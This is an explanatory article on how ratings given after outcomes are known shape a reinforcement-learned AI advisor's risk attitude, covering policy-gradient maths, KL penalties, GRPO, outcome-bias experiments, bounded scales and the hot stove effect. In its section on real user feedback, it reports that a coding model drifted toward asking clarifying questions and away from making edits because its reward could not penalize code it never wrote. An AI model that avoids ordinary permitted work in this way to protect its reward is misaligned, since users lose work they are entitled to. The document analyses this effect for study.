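# How asymmetric outcome-conditioned ratings shape a learned policy's risk attitude

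## How do ratings given after the outcome train an AI advisor?

An AI advisor is a system, now usually a language model, that advises people on decisions such as which supplier to use, whether to refinance a loan, or how to repair a piece of code. Developers often train such systems by reinforcement learning. The system makes a recommendation, somebody or something scores it, and a training program adjusts the system to make high-scoring recommendations more likely. When people supply the scores, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

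Raters in ordinary RLHF score an answer as soon as they have read it. They could instead score it after seeing how the advice turned out, which would make the score an outcome-conditioned rating.

Rating advice after the outcome is known can catch advice that sounded excellent and still failed, but it also makes ratings depend on luck. A sensible investment can lose money, and raters may mark the advice down for it even though the loss reveals nothing new about the decision (psychologists call this outcome bias). Luck cancels out over many ratings if good luck raises a rating exactly as much as equal bad luck lowers it. Training favours cautious advice when bad outcomes lower ratings more than equally good ones raise them, and it favours gambles when only a big win earns a high rating, even if nobody intends either result.

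### One recommendation and its rating

Suppose the owner of a small shop asks an AI advisor how to use some spare cash. She can fill a regular customer's standing order, which earns 2 (thousand dollars) for certain. She can stock a new product, which has an even chance of selling and earns 10 if it sells but loses 4 if it doesn't. Or she can bid for a large contract, which gives her a one in ten chance of making 30 and otherwise loses the 2 she spent on the bid.

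The advisor's *policy* is its rule for choosing what to recommend, and it assigns a probability to each option. In this example, each of the three options has a one in three chance before training, and the policy happens to draw the new product. The owner stocks it, it doesn't sell, and some weeks later she is down 4. She then rates the advice in the app. A training program compares her rating with the usual rating for advice in such cases and, because hers is low, makes "stock the new product" a little less probable for similar requests. If the product had sold, the same recommendation would have become a little more probable.

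Each option's outcome, X, has a *mean*, which is its average over many repetitions, and a *spread*, which the standard deviation measures.

| Option | Outcome | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (standing order) | 2 for certain | 2 | 0 |
| Risky (new product) | 10 or −4, equal chances | 3 | 7 |
| Long shot (contract bid) | 30 with chance 0.1, otherwise −2 | 1.2 | 9.6 |

*Luck* is the part of the outcome that the advisor could not have foreseen or controlled. If the odds in the table are all that anyone could have known, luck is the outcome minus the option's mean. For the risky option, luck is either +7 or −7. For the long shot, it is +28.8 on the rare win and −3.2 otherwise.

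A *rating curve*, g, turns an outcome x into a rating g(x). The simplest is g(x) = x, where the rating equals the profit. Raters have a *reference point*, the outcome they treat as neutral. One owner's might be breaking even, while another's might be the profit of 2 that the standing order would have brought in, so that a profit of 1 feels like a loss. On a straight rating curve, the reference point makes no difference to training, because moving it adds the same constant to every rating. It matters when the curve has a different slope on each side of it.

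A policy is *risk-neutral* if it chooses the option with the highest mean outcome regardless of spread, which here is the risky option. It is *risk-averse* if it gives up some mean outcome for less spread, so a policy that settles on the safe option gives up 1 per decision. It is *risk-seeking* if it gives up some mean outcome for more spread, as a policy that always recommends the long shot does. These terms describe only the policy's choices, not what happens inside the system.

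### Why the mean rating decides

The standard algorithms for this kind of training are policy-gradient methods. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* builds them all on one product: a number for how good the result was, times the direction in which to move the system's parameters so that the recommendation becomes more probable. With ratings as the measure of the result, it reads

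∇J = E[ g(X) · ∇ log π(a) ]

Here J is the average rating the policy earns, a is the option it recommends, π(a) is the probability of that option, E is an average over everything that could happen, and ∇ gives the direction in which changing the parameters increases a quantity fastest. A large positive rating raises π(a) sharply, and a negative one lowers it.

The probability of a whole episode is the probability that the policy makes the recommendation times the probability that the outcome follows. The logarithm of this probability is a sum of two terms, and the outcome's term drops out of the gradient because it contains none of the policy's parameters. Training can therefore change how often the advisor recommends stocking the new product, but not the odds that it sells, which is where luck comes in.

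That leaves luck with just one way in, through g(X), and averaging over luck turns g(X) into the mean rating of the option, E[g(X)|a]. For a policy that stores one adjustable score per option and converts the scores into probabilities in the usual way (a "softmax"), the average push on an option's score comes to

π(a) · ( E[g(X)|a] − J )

Training pushes an option up when its mean rating is above J, the policy's current average rating, and down when it is below. The expression doesn't include the spread of the ratings. If ratings equal outcomes and each option starts with a probability of one in three, J is about 2.07, and the pushes are about −0.02 for the safe option, +0.31 for the risky one and −0.29 for the long shot.

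No individual update looks like that. When the risky option fails, the training program compares −4 with 2.07 and pushes the option down by 6.07 units' worth. When it succeeds, the push is 7.93 upwards. Half of each makes +0.93, and over thousands of ratings that small surplus is what accumulates. (The subtraction of J is a "baseline". As Lambert shows, subtracting any number that doesn't depend on the recommendation leaves the average gradient unchanged, and it can make the individual updates much less noisy.)

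Even when the algorithm works as designed, training pushes towards the option with the highest mean *rating*, which may not be the one with the highest mean *outcome*. Suppose the app offers only a thumbs-up or nothing, and owners click whenever they made money. The mean ratings are 1 for the safe option, 0.5 for the risky one and 0.1 for the long shot. Training will favour the safe option, although it earns 1 less on average than the risky one. If owners instead click only after a profit above 20, the mean ratings are 0, 0 and 0.1, and training will favour the long shot, which has the worst mean outcome of the three.

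Many developers first fit a reward model, a second network that predicts the rating, and then train the policy on its predictions instead of on individual ratings. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal of RLHF as a policy that maximizes expected reward according to an estimate learned from people's feedback. The mean-rating rule still holds, because a reward model fit to numerical ratings by least squares, or to clicks by the usual classification loss, converges on the average rating for each recommendation. This averages out luck before the policy is trained, but the averages still depend on the shape of g.

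### The KL penalty

With nothing to hold it back, the policy would in the end put all its probability on the option with the top mean rating, however slim the lead. Developers often add a KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from the model that training started from, π_ref. The policy then maximizes

E[g(X)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over the policy's own recommendations. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate, and β sets its price. The best policy under this objective has a closed form:

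π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp( E[g(X)|a] / β )

The formula divides each option's mean rating by β, takes the exponential, multiplies it by the option's starting probability, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula through control theory to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, and remarks that the language-model literature largely rediscovered it. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, shows that for any policy, the objective equals a constant minus β times that policy's divergence from the formula's policy. A divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical policies, so the formula's policy is the only one that maximizes the objective.

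For the shop owner, with ratings equal to outcomes, β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the weights are e² ≈ 7.4, e³ ≈ 20.1 and e^1.2 ≈ 3.3. After rescaling, the policy recommends the safe option with probability 0.24, the risky one with 0.65 and the long shot with 0.11. Its mean outcome rises from 2.07 to about 2.57. With β = 10, the probabilities stay nearly equal (0.33, 0.36, 0.30), and with β = 0.1, the policy recommends the risky option more than 99.99% of the time.

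The policy still recommends the long shot 11% of the time because the penalty holds it near its starting point, which recommended the long shot a third of the time. Training cut that share by two thirds, so the remaining 11% isn't evidence of a taste for gambling. The direction in which training moved the probabilities indicates the policy's risk attitude.

The average in the formula belongs inside the exponential, because the objective contains only the mean reward. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) uses such an objective in a set-up very close to the shop owner's, where a learner picks one of a few actions and observes that action's mean reward plus noise. Averaging exp(g(X)/β) over the outcomes instead is an easy mistake, but it treats the policy as though it could choose whether the bid wins. The e³⁰ from a winning bid then gives the long shot a weight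 of about a trillion, and even ratings seem to produce a strongly risk-seeking policy.

Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of an accompanying course that 2026 recipes for training agents, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the penalty towards the starting model. The newer methods instead limit drift from the sampler, the recent copy of the policy that generated the training data. Zhang's method also measures its KL penalty from the sampler. Because the sampler is updated along with the policy, the tilt can compound. In the example, three exact rounds at β = 1, each starting from the result of the last, bring the probabilities to roughly 0.05, 0.95 and less than 0.01. Under such recipes, the starting model's habits have less and less influence on the policy, and the mean ratings have more.

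### Group normalization

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular algorithm for training language models, has the policy answer the same request several times. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The mean is just another baseline, but dividing by the standard deviation can make training depart from the mean-rating rule.

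Take a group of four runs in which the advisor recommends the safe option three times and the long shot once. If the bid fails, its rating is 4 below the others. If it wins, its rating is 28 above them. After the division these come out as −1.73 and +1.73, because the size of the gap sets the size of the divisor. Now raise the prize from 30 to 60. Bidding has become the better option, with a mean of 4.2, and yet the two scores haven't changed at all. Since bids fail nine times in ten, training on such groups would push the policy away from them. (In a very large group a single outcome hardly moves the divisor, and the ranking by mean rating comes back.)

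Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to put probabilities on events from the prediction market Polymarket. The reward was the negative of the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Under that score, confident misses are rare but heavily penalized, and dividing rewards by their group's standard deviation shrank those large penalties. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without it, 7.9% did, though that version had other problems and sometimes produced gibberish.

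### Neutral over ratings, averse over outcomes

Apart from the division in GRPO, every learner described so far is risk-neutral over *ratings*, so it treats a coin flip between a rating of 0 and a rating of 10 as equal to a certain 5. Whether the resulting policy is also risk-neutral over money depends on g. If g is a straight line, it is. If g gives a thumbs-up for any profit, the same learner produces a policy that prefers a certain 2 to a gamble that averages 3, which is risk aversion over outcomes. This risk aversion comes from g, so an audit of the training algorithm alone would not reveal it.

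A risk attitude can also come from the training algorithm. A developer could subtract a penalty for variance from the reward, which would make the policy averse to risk in the ratings themselves. If the ratings equaled the outcomes, its advice might look identical to the thumbs-up policy's. But correcting the thumbs-up policy would require changing how ratings depend on outcomes, while correcting this one would require changing how training uses the ratings.

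### Where such ratings arise

Forecasting offers the clearest cases because there is little dispute about how events turned out. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on a daily cycle. At 20:00 the system collects questions about the next day, and the model searches the web and gives a probability for each. At 20:30 the following evening, the system looks up what happened, assigns rewards and updates the model. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses more than 2,100 Polymarket questions that had already resolved, and hides from the model anything published after each question's cutoff date.

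In these systems, a formula rates the forecasts instead of a person. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) rewards the model with the logarithm of the probability it gave to what occurred. A forecast of 99% loses 0.01 points when it is right and 4.6 when it is wrong. Developers choose the log score because it is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that a forecaster earns the highest mean score by reporting the probability it holds. Training follows the mean rating, so it encourages the model to report that probability, and lopsided scoring is therefore not a fault in itself.

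The outcomes can also be simulated. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) have a language model play out the consequences of advice before an evaluator rates it. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built a simulated produce wholesaler where a model does the buying for 90 days and is then graded once, on the change in the value of the business. Because the grade is profit, this is again the straight rating curve. They trained an open model on continuations of archived runs and tested it on a business that was not in its training data. The share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by $1,489, but with a standard error of $1,133, that gain could still be noise.

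An AI advisor can also learn from the reactions of real users, but these may come late. *DMRL* (2026) notes that in advertising, a purchase may come long after the advertisement, and a system that scores too early records a slow success as a failure. Chatbot companies mostly settle for quicker signals. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot on heart reactions, which users attach to about 0.1% of messages. They also list slower signals that a developer might use, such as whether the user comes back the next day.

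The software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on how programmers respond to its work, mostly within an hour of a suggested edit. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Composer drifted towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and code it never wrote could not earn a penalty. Its editing rate fell until the team changed the reward. This fits the mean-rating rule well, since a learner that is risk-neutral over reward will ask a question whenever a risky edit has a lower mean reward. The episode shows how a quirk in scoring can teach a model to avoid risky edits, but it doesn't establish risk aversion over outcomes, because Jackson and colleagues don't estimate what the missing edits would have been worth to users.

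The shop owner who lost 4 sets her own rating curve. When she chooses a number in the app, no developer has decided how many points to deduct for that loss. Cursor's engineers, by contrast, could rewrite their reward function once they saw the problem, and forecasting researchers pick their scoring rule in advance.

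## Do people punish bad outcomes more than they reward good ones?

Finding the shape of the shop owner's rating curve requires studying how people rate. Ratings may rise after good luck and fall after bad luck. A separate claim is that they change more for a loss than for a gain of the same size. The *penalty ratio*, λ, measures this second effect. It is the number of rating points deducted per unit of loss divided by the number added per unit of gain. If losing 1 lowers the advisor's rating by two points and gaining 1 raises it by one point, λ is 2.

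Psychologists and economists have repeatedly shown that luck affects ratings. There is much less evidence on λ, and it is mixed.

### Ratings move with luck

A bad result can be a fair reason to think less of a decision, because the decision maker may have known things the rater doesn't, and the result is a clue to what they knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, removed this reason by giving raters all the relevant information the decision maker had, including the odds.

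In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition can have a bypass operation. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Twenty undergraduates rated that decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs of medical cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70 points. That is probably an underestimate, because each student saw both versions of a case, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it.

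Medical cases leave some doubt about what a real physician might have known, so Baron and Hershey also had 40 students judge choices such as taking a certain $200 or an 80% chance of $300, with a fair roulette wheel deciding the outcome. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated choices that won 9.9 points higher than identical choices that lost. They also rated a choice 5.0 points higher when the rejected option turned out badly.

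Most of the students Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes shouldn't count, but those students still showed the bias. Online raters seem to object less to counting outcomes. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered replication of the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. On average, they agreed that they should take the outcome into account (between 4.1 and 4.5 on a five-point scale). Their ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision himself, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations. Among the 44 people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, the gap was still 0.64.

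Unlike these raters, those in *Good decision vs. good results* (König-Kersting, Pollmann and colleagues, 2021) had something at stake. In the first experiment, an agent divided 100 points belonging to a principal between a safe asset and a risky one. The risky asset returned +250% with probability one third and otherwise lost everything. The principal, who knew these odds and saw how much the agent had invested, could then pay the agent a bonus of up to 100 points. Principals who already knew the result paid 28.8 points on average after a win and 10.5 after a loss. Principals who decided before the result was known paid about 19 either way. Luck affected the bonuses even though the same pairs played five rounds, which gave principals a reason to reward good decisions to encourage more of them in later rounds.

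In the third experiment, each principal asked for one of five investment strategies, from "very conservative" to "aggressive growth", saw what the agent had done and how it had turned out, and then picked a message to express satisfaction with the decision. On a scale where zero is neutral, agents who followed the request and lost scored 0.6, while agents who ignored it and won scored 1.1. An advisor trained on such messages would score higher for ignoring its instructions and getting lucky than for following them and getting unlucky.

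### Splitting the gap into praise and blame

We can't infer anything about λ from the gaps between ratings after success and after failure. As Aiyer and colleagues point out, neither their study nor the experiment it replicated included people who rated the decision without learning the outcome. The gap of 1.36 points for the physician could therefore come entirely from blame for the death or entirely from praise for the cure. The stakes are also unequal, since the cure adds five years of life and the death takes away about ten.

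Field evidence has the same problem. *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?* (Ferguson, 2025) compares coaches' ratings of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses, when the players had presumably performed about equally well. Ferguson concludes that coaches over-react to negative outcomes, sharply lowering their ratings, and that player turnover triples. This is good evidence that experts show outcome bias even when a lot is at stake. But a difference between narrow wins and narrow losses can't by itself show whether coaches punish losses more than they reward wins.

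To estimate λ, researchers need a neutral baseline rating and the sizes of the gain and the loss. One of Baron and Hershey's experiments comes close to providing these. They asked 111 students how much they would pay, or would need to be paid, to let another student choose card decks for them. Then they described two choices the other student had made, which had either both won $20 or both won nothing, and asked again. Of the 56 students who read about wins, 18 became more willing to hand over the choice and 1 became less willing. Of the 55 who read about losses, 20 became less willing and 5 became more willing. By this crude count, praise and blame were about equal.

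König-Kersting and colleagues also measured a neutral point, the bonus that principals paid before they knew the result. A win raised the bonus by 9.9 points and a loss lowered it by 8.3, but the difference between these effects was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, 297 people read about a financial adviser who had put either $1,500 or $8,500 of their $10,000 into the same risky asset, and rated their satisfaction with the decision. Good results raised satisfaction strongly, while bad results lowered it only modestly, and not significantly for the $1,500 investment. König-Kersting and colleagues call this a positivity bias, the opposite of what λ > 1 seems to predict.

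It isn't quite the opposite, though, because λ is a ratio per unit of outcome. A win in these experiments gained 2.5 times the stake, and a loss cost only the stake. The bonus therefore moved by about 4.0 points per stake gained and 8.3 per stake lost, which makes λ about 2.1 if principals treated breaking even as neutral. That estimate isn't very reliable either, because bonuses rose with the size of a win but didn't detectably fall with the size of a loss. A principal whose agent lost 80 points paid about as much as one whose agent lost 20. This may be partly because a bonus can't go below zero. On a rating scale with more room at the bottom, the same principals might have given lower ratings for larger losses.

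### The client-rating experiments

*Delegated risk‑taking, accountability, and outcome bias* (Gillenkirch and Velthuis, 2023) reports the closest match to an advisor that learns from ratings. In three laboratory experiments, a decision maker chose between a low-risk and a high-risk option for a client. Both options paid 20 units on average, with outcomes between 0 and 40, and four units were worth a euro. The decision maker knew which kind of risk the client preferred from a similar choice the client had made earlier. After seeing the outcome, the client rated the decision maker from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). Each session had 12 clients and 12 decision makers, and each client was paired once with each decision maker over 12 rounds. In half of the sessions with ratings, the clients also saw a ranking of all the clients' outcomes.

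In the first two experiments, clients saw which option the decision maker had picked. In Experiment 1, ratings served only as feedback. Without the ranking on the screen, choosing the option the client preferred raised the rating by 1.15 points, and an outcome above 20 rather than below it raised the rating by 1.72. In Experiment 2, ratings determined the decision makers' pay, and clients gave the choice much less weight. Choosing the preferred option raised the rating by 0.38 points, and a good outcome raised it by 1.78. With the ranking on the screen, the effects were 0.14 and 2.64 points.

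In Experiment 3, clients could not see the choice, so the outcome was their only clue to it. A result below 16 or above 24 pointed to the high-risk option, and a result in between pointed to the low-risk one. Clients who wanted low risk should therefore have rated middling results highest, and those who wanted high risk should have rated extreme results highest. But the two groups' ratings were almost identical, and both groups gave higher ratings for more money.

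Because this experiment sorts outcomes into low, medium and high, it gives the most direct look at the shape of the curve.

| Average rating (1–7) | Low (below 16) | Medium (16–24) | High (above 24) | Fall from medium to low | Rise from medium to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ranking | 2.47 | 4.58 | 5.72 | 2.11 | 1.14 |
| With ranking | 2.23 | 4.39 | 6.41 | 2.16 | 2.02 |

Without the ranking, the fall is 1.85 times the rise. With it, the two are nearly equal, at a ratio of 1.07. The ranking made the rise much larger and barely changed the fall, and only the change in the rise was statistically significant.

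A gamble that is equally likely to give a low or a high result has a mean rating of about 4.10 without the ranking, well below the 4.58 for an option that always gives a medium result. With the ranking, the means are 4.32 and 4.39. Training on these ratings would therefore push a policy firmly away from the gamble without the ranking, but hardly at all with it. Clients who wanted high risk gave the same ratings as everyone else, so the policy could not learn from the ratings to treat them differently.

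The figure of 1.85 is based on the averages of 36 clients and assumes that low and high results are equally far from the middle, which the cut-offs at 16 and 24 suggest but don't guarantee. The scale also leaves less room for ratings to rise than to fall, since a medium rating of 4.58 can drop by 3.58 points but rise by only 2.42. As shares of the available room, the fall was 59% and the rise 47%, a much milder asymmetry. With the ranking, the shares were 64% and 77%, so clients used more of the room above than of the room below. The curve could flatten because clients care less about gains or because they run out of scale. This distinction is important for judging whether people are harsh by nature, but it makes no difference for training, because the policy receives only the numbers.

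Nor does a ranking reliably even things out. In Experiment 2, where clients could see the choice, adding the ranking raised the average rating for above-average outcomes by 0.22 points and cut the rating for below-average outcomes by 0.64. There it mostly added blame, whereas in Experiment 3 it mostly added praise. (Some of this may come from changes in how extreme the outcomes were, because the ranking also changed what the decision makers chose.)

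### How the decision makers responded

Ratings influenced the people who received them. In Experiment 1, decision makers who received no ratings chose their client's preferred option 66.7% of the time. With ratings, that rose to 75.7%. When everyone could also see the ranking, it fell to 66.0%, and Gillenkirch and Velthuis attribute the drop to a shift towards the high-risk option. The ratings had hardly changed, so the decision makers seem to have reacted directly to the ranking.

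In Experiment 2, the ranking cut the share of choices that matched the client's preference from 76.1% to 56.5%. The drop was largest when the client and decision maker had different risk preferences, from 70.2% to 38.6%. Gillenkirch and Velthuis find that outcome bias explains part of the drop. Decision makers were more likely to make the right choice if they had seen clients reward it, and the ranking led clients to reward it less.

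But Experiment 2 can't show how ratings alone would have changed decision makers' appetite for risk, because the pay scheme itself encouraged some of them to take risks. Each was ranked against eleven others by average rating. The top four earned 80, 60, 40 and 20 units, the next four earned 10 each, and the last four earned nothing. Someone in the middle four could gain up to 70 units by moving up but lose only 10 by moving down, which is a reason to take risks even if every client's rating curve is a straight line.

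Experiment 3 used the same pay scheme, but its choices are still suggestive. The percentages that Gillenkirch and Velthuis report imply that decision makers took the high-risk option about 42% of the time without the ranking and about 62% with it. Clients penalized low outcomes more than they rewarded high ones only without the ranking, so the mean-rating rule would predict this difference. But the decision makers could see the ranking too, so it could equally have made them more competitive, as it seems to have done in Experiment 1.

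*Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025) found that agents investing for a principal took the same amount of risk whether the principal decided on their reward before or after learning the outcome. The agents invested either on their own judgment or by using an algorithm, and the principal rewarded or penalized them by results in both cases. In a handful of rounds, people may not work out how ratings depend on outcomes. Training that averages thousands of ratings doesn't require this understanding, so the agents' behavior is weak evidence about what a trained policy would do.

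### Ratings of AI advice

Very few studies directly measure whether people punish AI advice for bad outcomes more than they reward it for good ones. Doing so would require people to rate the same advice after good, neutral and bad luck of known size. Each existing study meets part of this requirement, and the best one concerns a simple image-recognition aid rather than a language model.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) found that an automated aid's failures changed people's trust in it more than its successes did. In the study, 75 people tried to recognize pictures they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials, the participant picked one of two pictures, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether that choice was correct, and then rated their trust in the aid on a continuous scale. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

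Somebody with no bias would show the same pattern, so it does not establish that λ > 1. Suppose a user has seen the aid get 8 trials out of 10 right and trusts it 80%. One more success raises the average to 82%, while a failure lowers it to 73%. The failure counts four times as much only because it is rarer. The same arithmetic applies to older experiments that Yang and colleagues review, where trust in a mostly reliable machine grew slowly and dropped sharply after an occasional fault.

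The same study also found that when the aid was wrong, it lost more trust if the participant's final answer was wrong too. This result is harder to explain away than the first. The aid had made the same mistake either way, so the extra loss of trust looks like outcome bias, with participants penalizing the aid for a bad outcome.

Chatbot ratings are similarly lopsided. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated the reliability of a helpful assistant at 4.1 on a seven-point scale, a mixed one at 3.9 and an unhelpful one at 2.5. The unhelpful assistant was therefore rated 1.4 points below the mixed one, while the helpful assistant was rated only 0.2 points above it. Here too, the assistants differed in accuracy, so the lower rating isn't a punishment for bad luck.

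In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska tested the common expectation that people forgive a machine less than a person. Their 212 participants read about decisions that had gone badly, such as waiting to buy airline tickets and then paying more. After following wrong advice, participants were no less willing to return to an algorithm than to a human expert. Every story ended badly, so we can't use the experiment to compare blame with praise.

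People may react less strongly to a machine's results than to a person's. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical sequences of results and attributed them to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A higher rate of past success changed people's beliefs most when they thought the forecaster was human. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), a technician's failure lowered trust in the technician but had no significant effect on trust in the AI involved, although the analysis didn't test whether the two effects differed.

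If people react half as strongly to both an AI's good results and its bad ones, λ stays the same and the policy just gets a weaker signal. λ changes only if one reaction weakens more than the other. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports a pattern of that kind. People judged someone who had delegated a task to a machine the same as someone who had delegated it to a person when things went well, but more leniently when things went badly. However, that leniency was toward the person who delegated. The blame may have moved to the machine, and ratings of the machine are what matter here.

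### A trait of raters, or of the rating screen?

Some of the evidence fits a general human tendency to react more strongly to bad outcomes. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval battle game with two AI advisors, one for attack and one for defense. Players changed strategy more after bad games than after good ones, particularly if they had been playing aggressively, and heavy defeats made them more cautious. They also tended to adjust the wrong part of their strategy, delaying their attacks when the timing of their defense had mattered more. But changing tactics after a loss may be sensible, and it doesn't follow that the same players would punish an advisor for bad outcomes more than they would reward it for good ones.

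If punishing bad outcomes more than rewarding good ones were a fixed trait, λ should be roughly the same whenever similar people rate similar outcomes. The client-rating experiments come closest to testing this, and λ fell from 1.85 to 1.07 there when the experimenters added a ranking to the screen. The other studies vary just as much. Principals paying bonuses reacted slightly more to wins than to losses, but about twice as much to losses when the reaction is measured per point of money. Their bonuses could not fall far below the usual payment, which hides part of their reaction to losses, and the clients' ratings could not rise far above the usual rating, which hides part of their reaction to wins.

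Human raters seem to show outcome bias reliably, but λ seems to be more a property of the whole rating setup, including the scale, the comparison shown and whether the rater can see the decision. Values between 1 and 2 are a reasonable guess for ratings on a short scale, but developers can't assume that a published value will fit their own users. If the shop owner's app started showing her how other shops had done that month, the shape of her rating curve might well change. The two experiments that tested this with paid decision makers gave conflicting results on whether the comparison would add mostly praise or mostly blame.

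## Does symmetric luck change what the policy learns, or only slow it down?

The penalty ratio λ varies with the rating setup, so λ = 1 is a useful baseline. Ratings then treat gains and losses alike, and any risk attitude the policy learns must come from something other than asymmetric ratings. With a straight rating curve and an ordinary policy-gradient learner, luck only slows training, but common training setups break several of the conditions that the proof of this requires.

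### Why even luck averages out

Write a rating as R = m(a) + ε, where m(a) is the mean rating of option a and ε is luck. Assume that luck averages zero for every option, so that E[ε | a] = 0. One training update moves the policy's parameters in proportion to

(R − b) · ∇ log π(a)

where b is the baseline. Substituting for R splits the update in two:

(m(a) − b) · ∇ log π(a) + ε · ∇ log π(a)

The first part is the update without luck. In the second part, ∇ log π(a) is constant for any given recommendation, so averaging over luck multiplies it by E[ε | a], which is zero. Luck therefore leaves the expected update unchanged. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) starts from the same fact for language models that answer questions whose correct answers are random.

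Luck has to average zero for each option separately, because good luck on one option can't make up for bad luck on another. It doesn't have to be symmetric. The contract bid's luck is +28.8 one time in ten and −3.2 otherwise, which averages zero because 0.1 × 28.8 = 0.9 × 3.2.

What luck does change is the variance of the updates. For a single parameter, it adds

E[ σ(a)² · (∇ log π(a))² ]

where σ(a) is the standard deviation of option a's ratings. When the shop owner's ratings equal her outcomes, the average push on the risky option's score at the start of training is +0.31, with or without luck. Without luck, a single push has a standard deviation of 0.25. With luck, the standard deviation is 3.28, more than ten times the average push.

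### What luck costs in ratings

The safe option always earns 2, and the risky one averages 3 with a standard deviation of 7. After n ratings of the risky option, their average has a standard error of 7/√n, so the gap of 1 between the options equals two standard errors when n is 196. After 25 ratings, the risky option has about a one in five chance of looking worse than the safe one. After 196, that chance is about 2%. Since the policy starts out recommending the risky option a third of the time, collecting 196 ratings of it would take nearly 600 ratings in all.

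In general, the number of ratings needed is (2σ/Δ)², where σ is the spread and Δ is the gap between the means. Doubling the spread or halving the gap quadruples this number. If the new product averaged 2.5 instead of 3 with the same spread, distinguishing it from the standing order would take 784 ratings.

The same argument applies to a policy-gradient program, even though it never compares averages directly, because its many small steps add up to an average. The proof shows that symmetric luck doesn't bias the average update, but an unlucky run can still end with the wrong policy if it is short or takes large steps.

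### Scales with a top and a bottom

Most rating scales have a minimum and a maximum, and luck can't push a rating past them. Suppose a piece of advice deserves 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, and luck moves its rating up or down by 1 with equal chances. Bad luck gives 3.5, but good luck gives 5 instead of 5.5, so the average is 4.25. Near the bottom of the scale, luck raises the average instead. Advice that deserves 1.5 gets 2.5 or 1, which averages 1.75. At 3, the same luck leaves the average unchanged, since both 2 and 4 fit on the scale.

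Clipping therefore makes training favour predictable options among good ones and variable options among poor ones. An option that always scores 4.3 beats one that varies with luck and averages 4.5 before clipping, although the 4.3 option is worse advice. Similarly, an option that always scores 1.7 loses to a variable one that averages 1.5 before clipping.

The shop owner could easily run into this. Say she gives 3 stars for breaking even and adds or removes half a star for each $1,000 of profit or loss. If the scale had no limits, the mean ratings would be 4 for the safe option, 4.5 for the risky one and 3.6 for the long shot. On a scale from 1 to 5, the risky option's win, worth 8 stars, counts as 5, and its mean falls to 3. The long shot's mean falls to 2.3. Training then favours the safe option, even though she values gains and losses equally and did her best to report them. She could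 stretch the scale so that a loss of $4,000 gets 1 star and a profit of $30,000 gets 5. But then the safe and risky options would be only 0.12 stars apart, and if she rounded to whole stars, both would average exactly 2.

Scoring formulas can also have limits. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, set a floor of −5 on a logarithmic score to prevent infinite penalties. Levy was scoring forecasts against market prices. If a developer used that floor when scoring forecasts against actual outcomes, the score would no longer reward honesty about very unlikely events. For an event with a 1% chance, an honest forecast would average −0.056, which is worse than the −0.050 average for a forecast of zero.

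### Learners that choose their own data

An advisor gets ratings only for the advice it gives, so early bad luck can make it stop giving some advice before it gets the ratings that would have corrected its estimate. Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

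A small example shows the bias. If the new product instead earns 9 or loses 5 with equal chances, its mean is 2, the same as the standing order's. A learner tries it once, and tries it again only if the first try went well. Half the time, the first try fails and the learner's estimate stays at −5. A quarter of the time, the estimate ends up at 9, and a quarter of the time at 2. These estimates average 0.25, although the true mean is 2 and good and bad luck were equally likely, because the learner checks a good first result with a second try but never checks a bad one.

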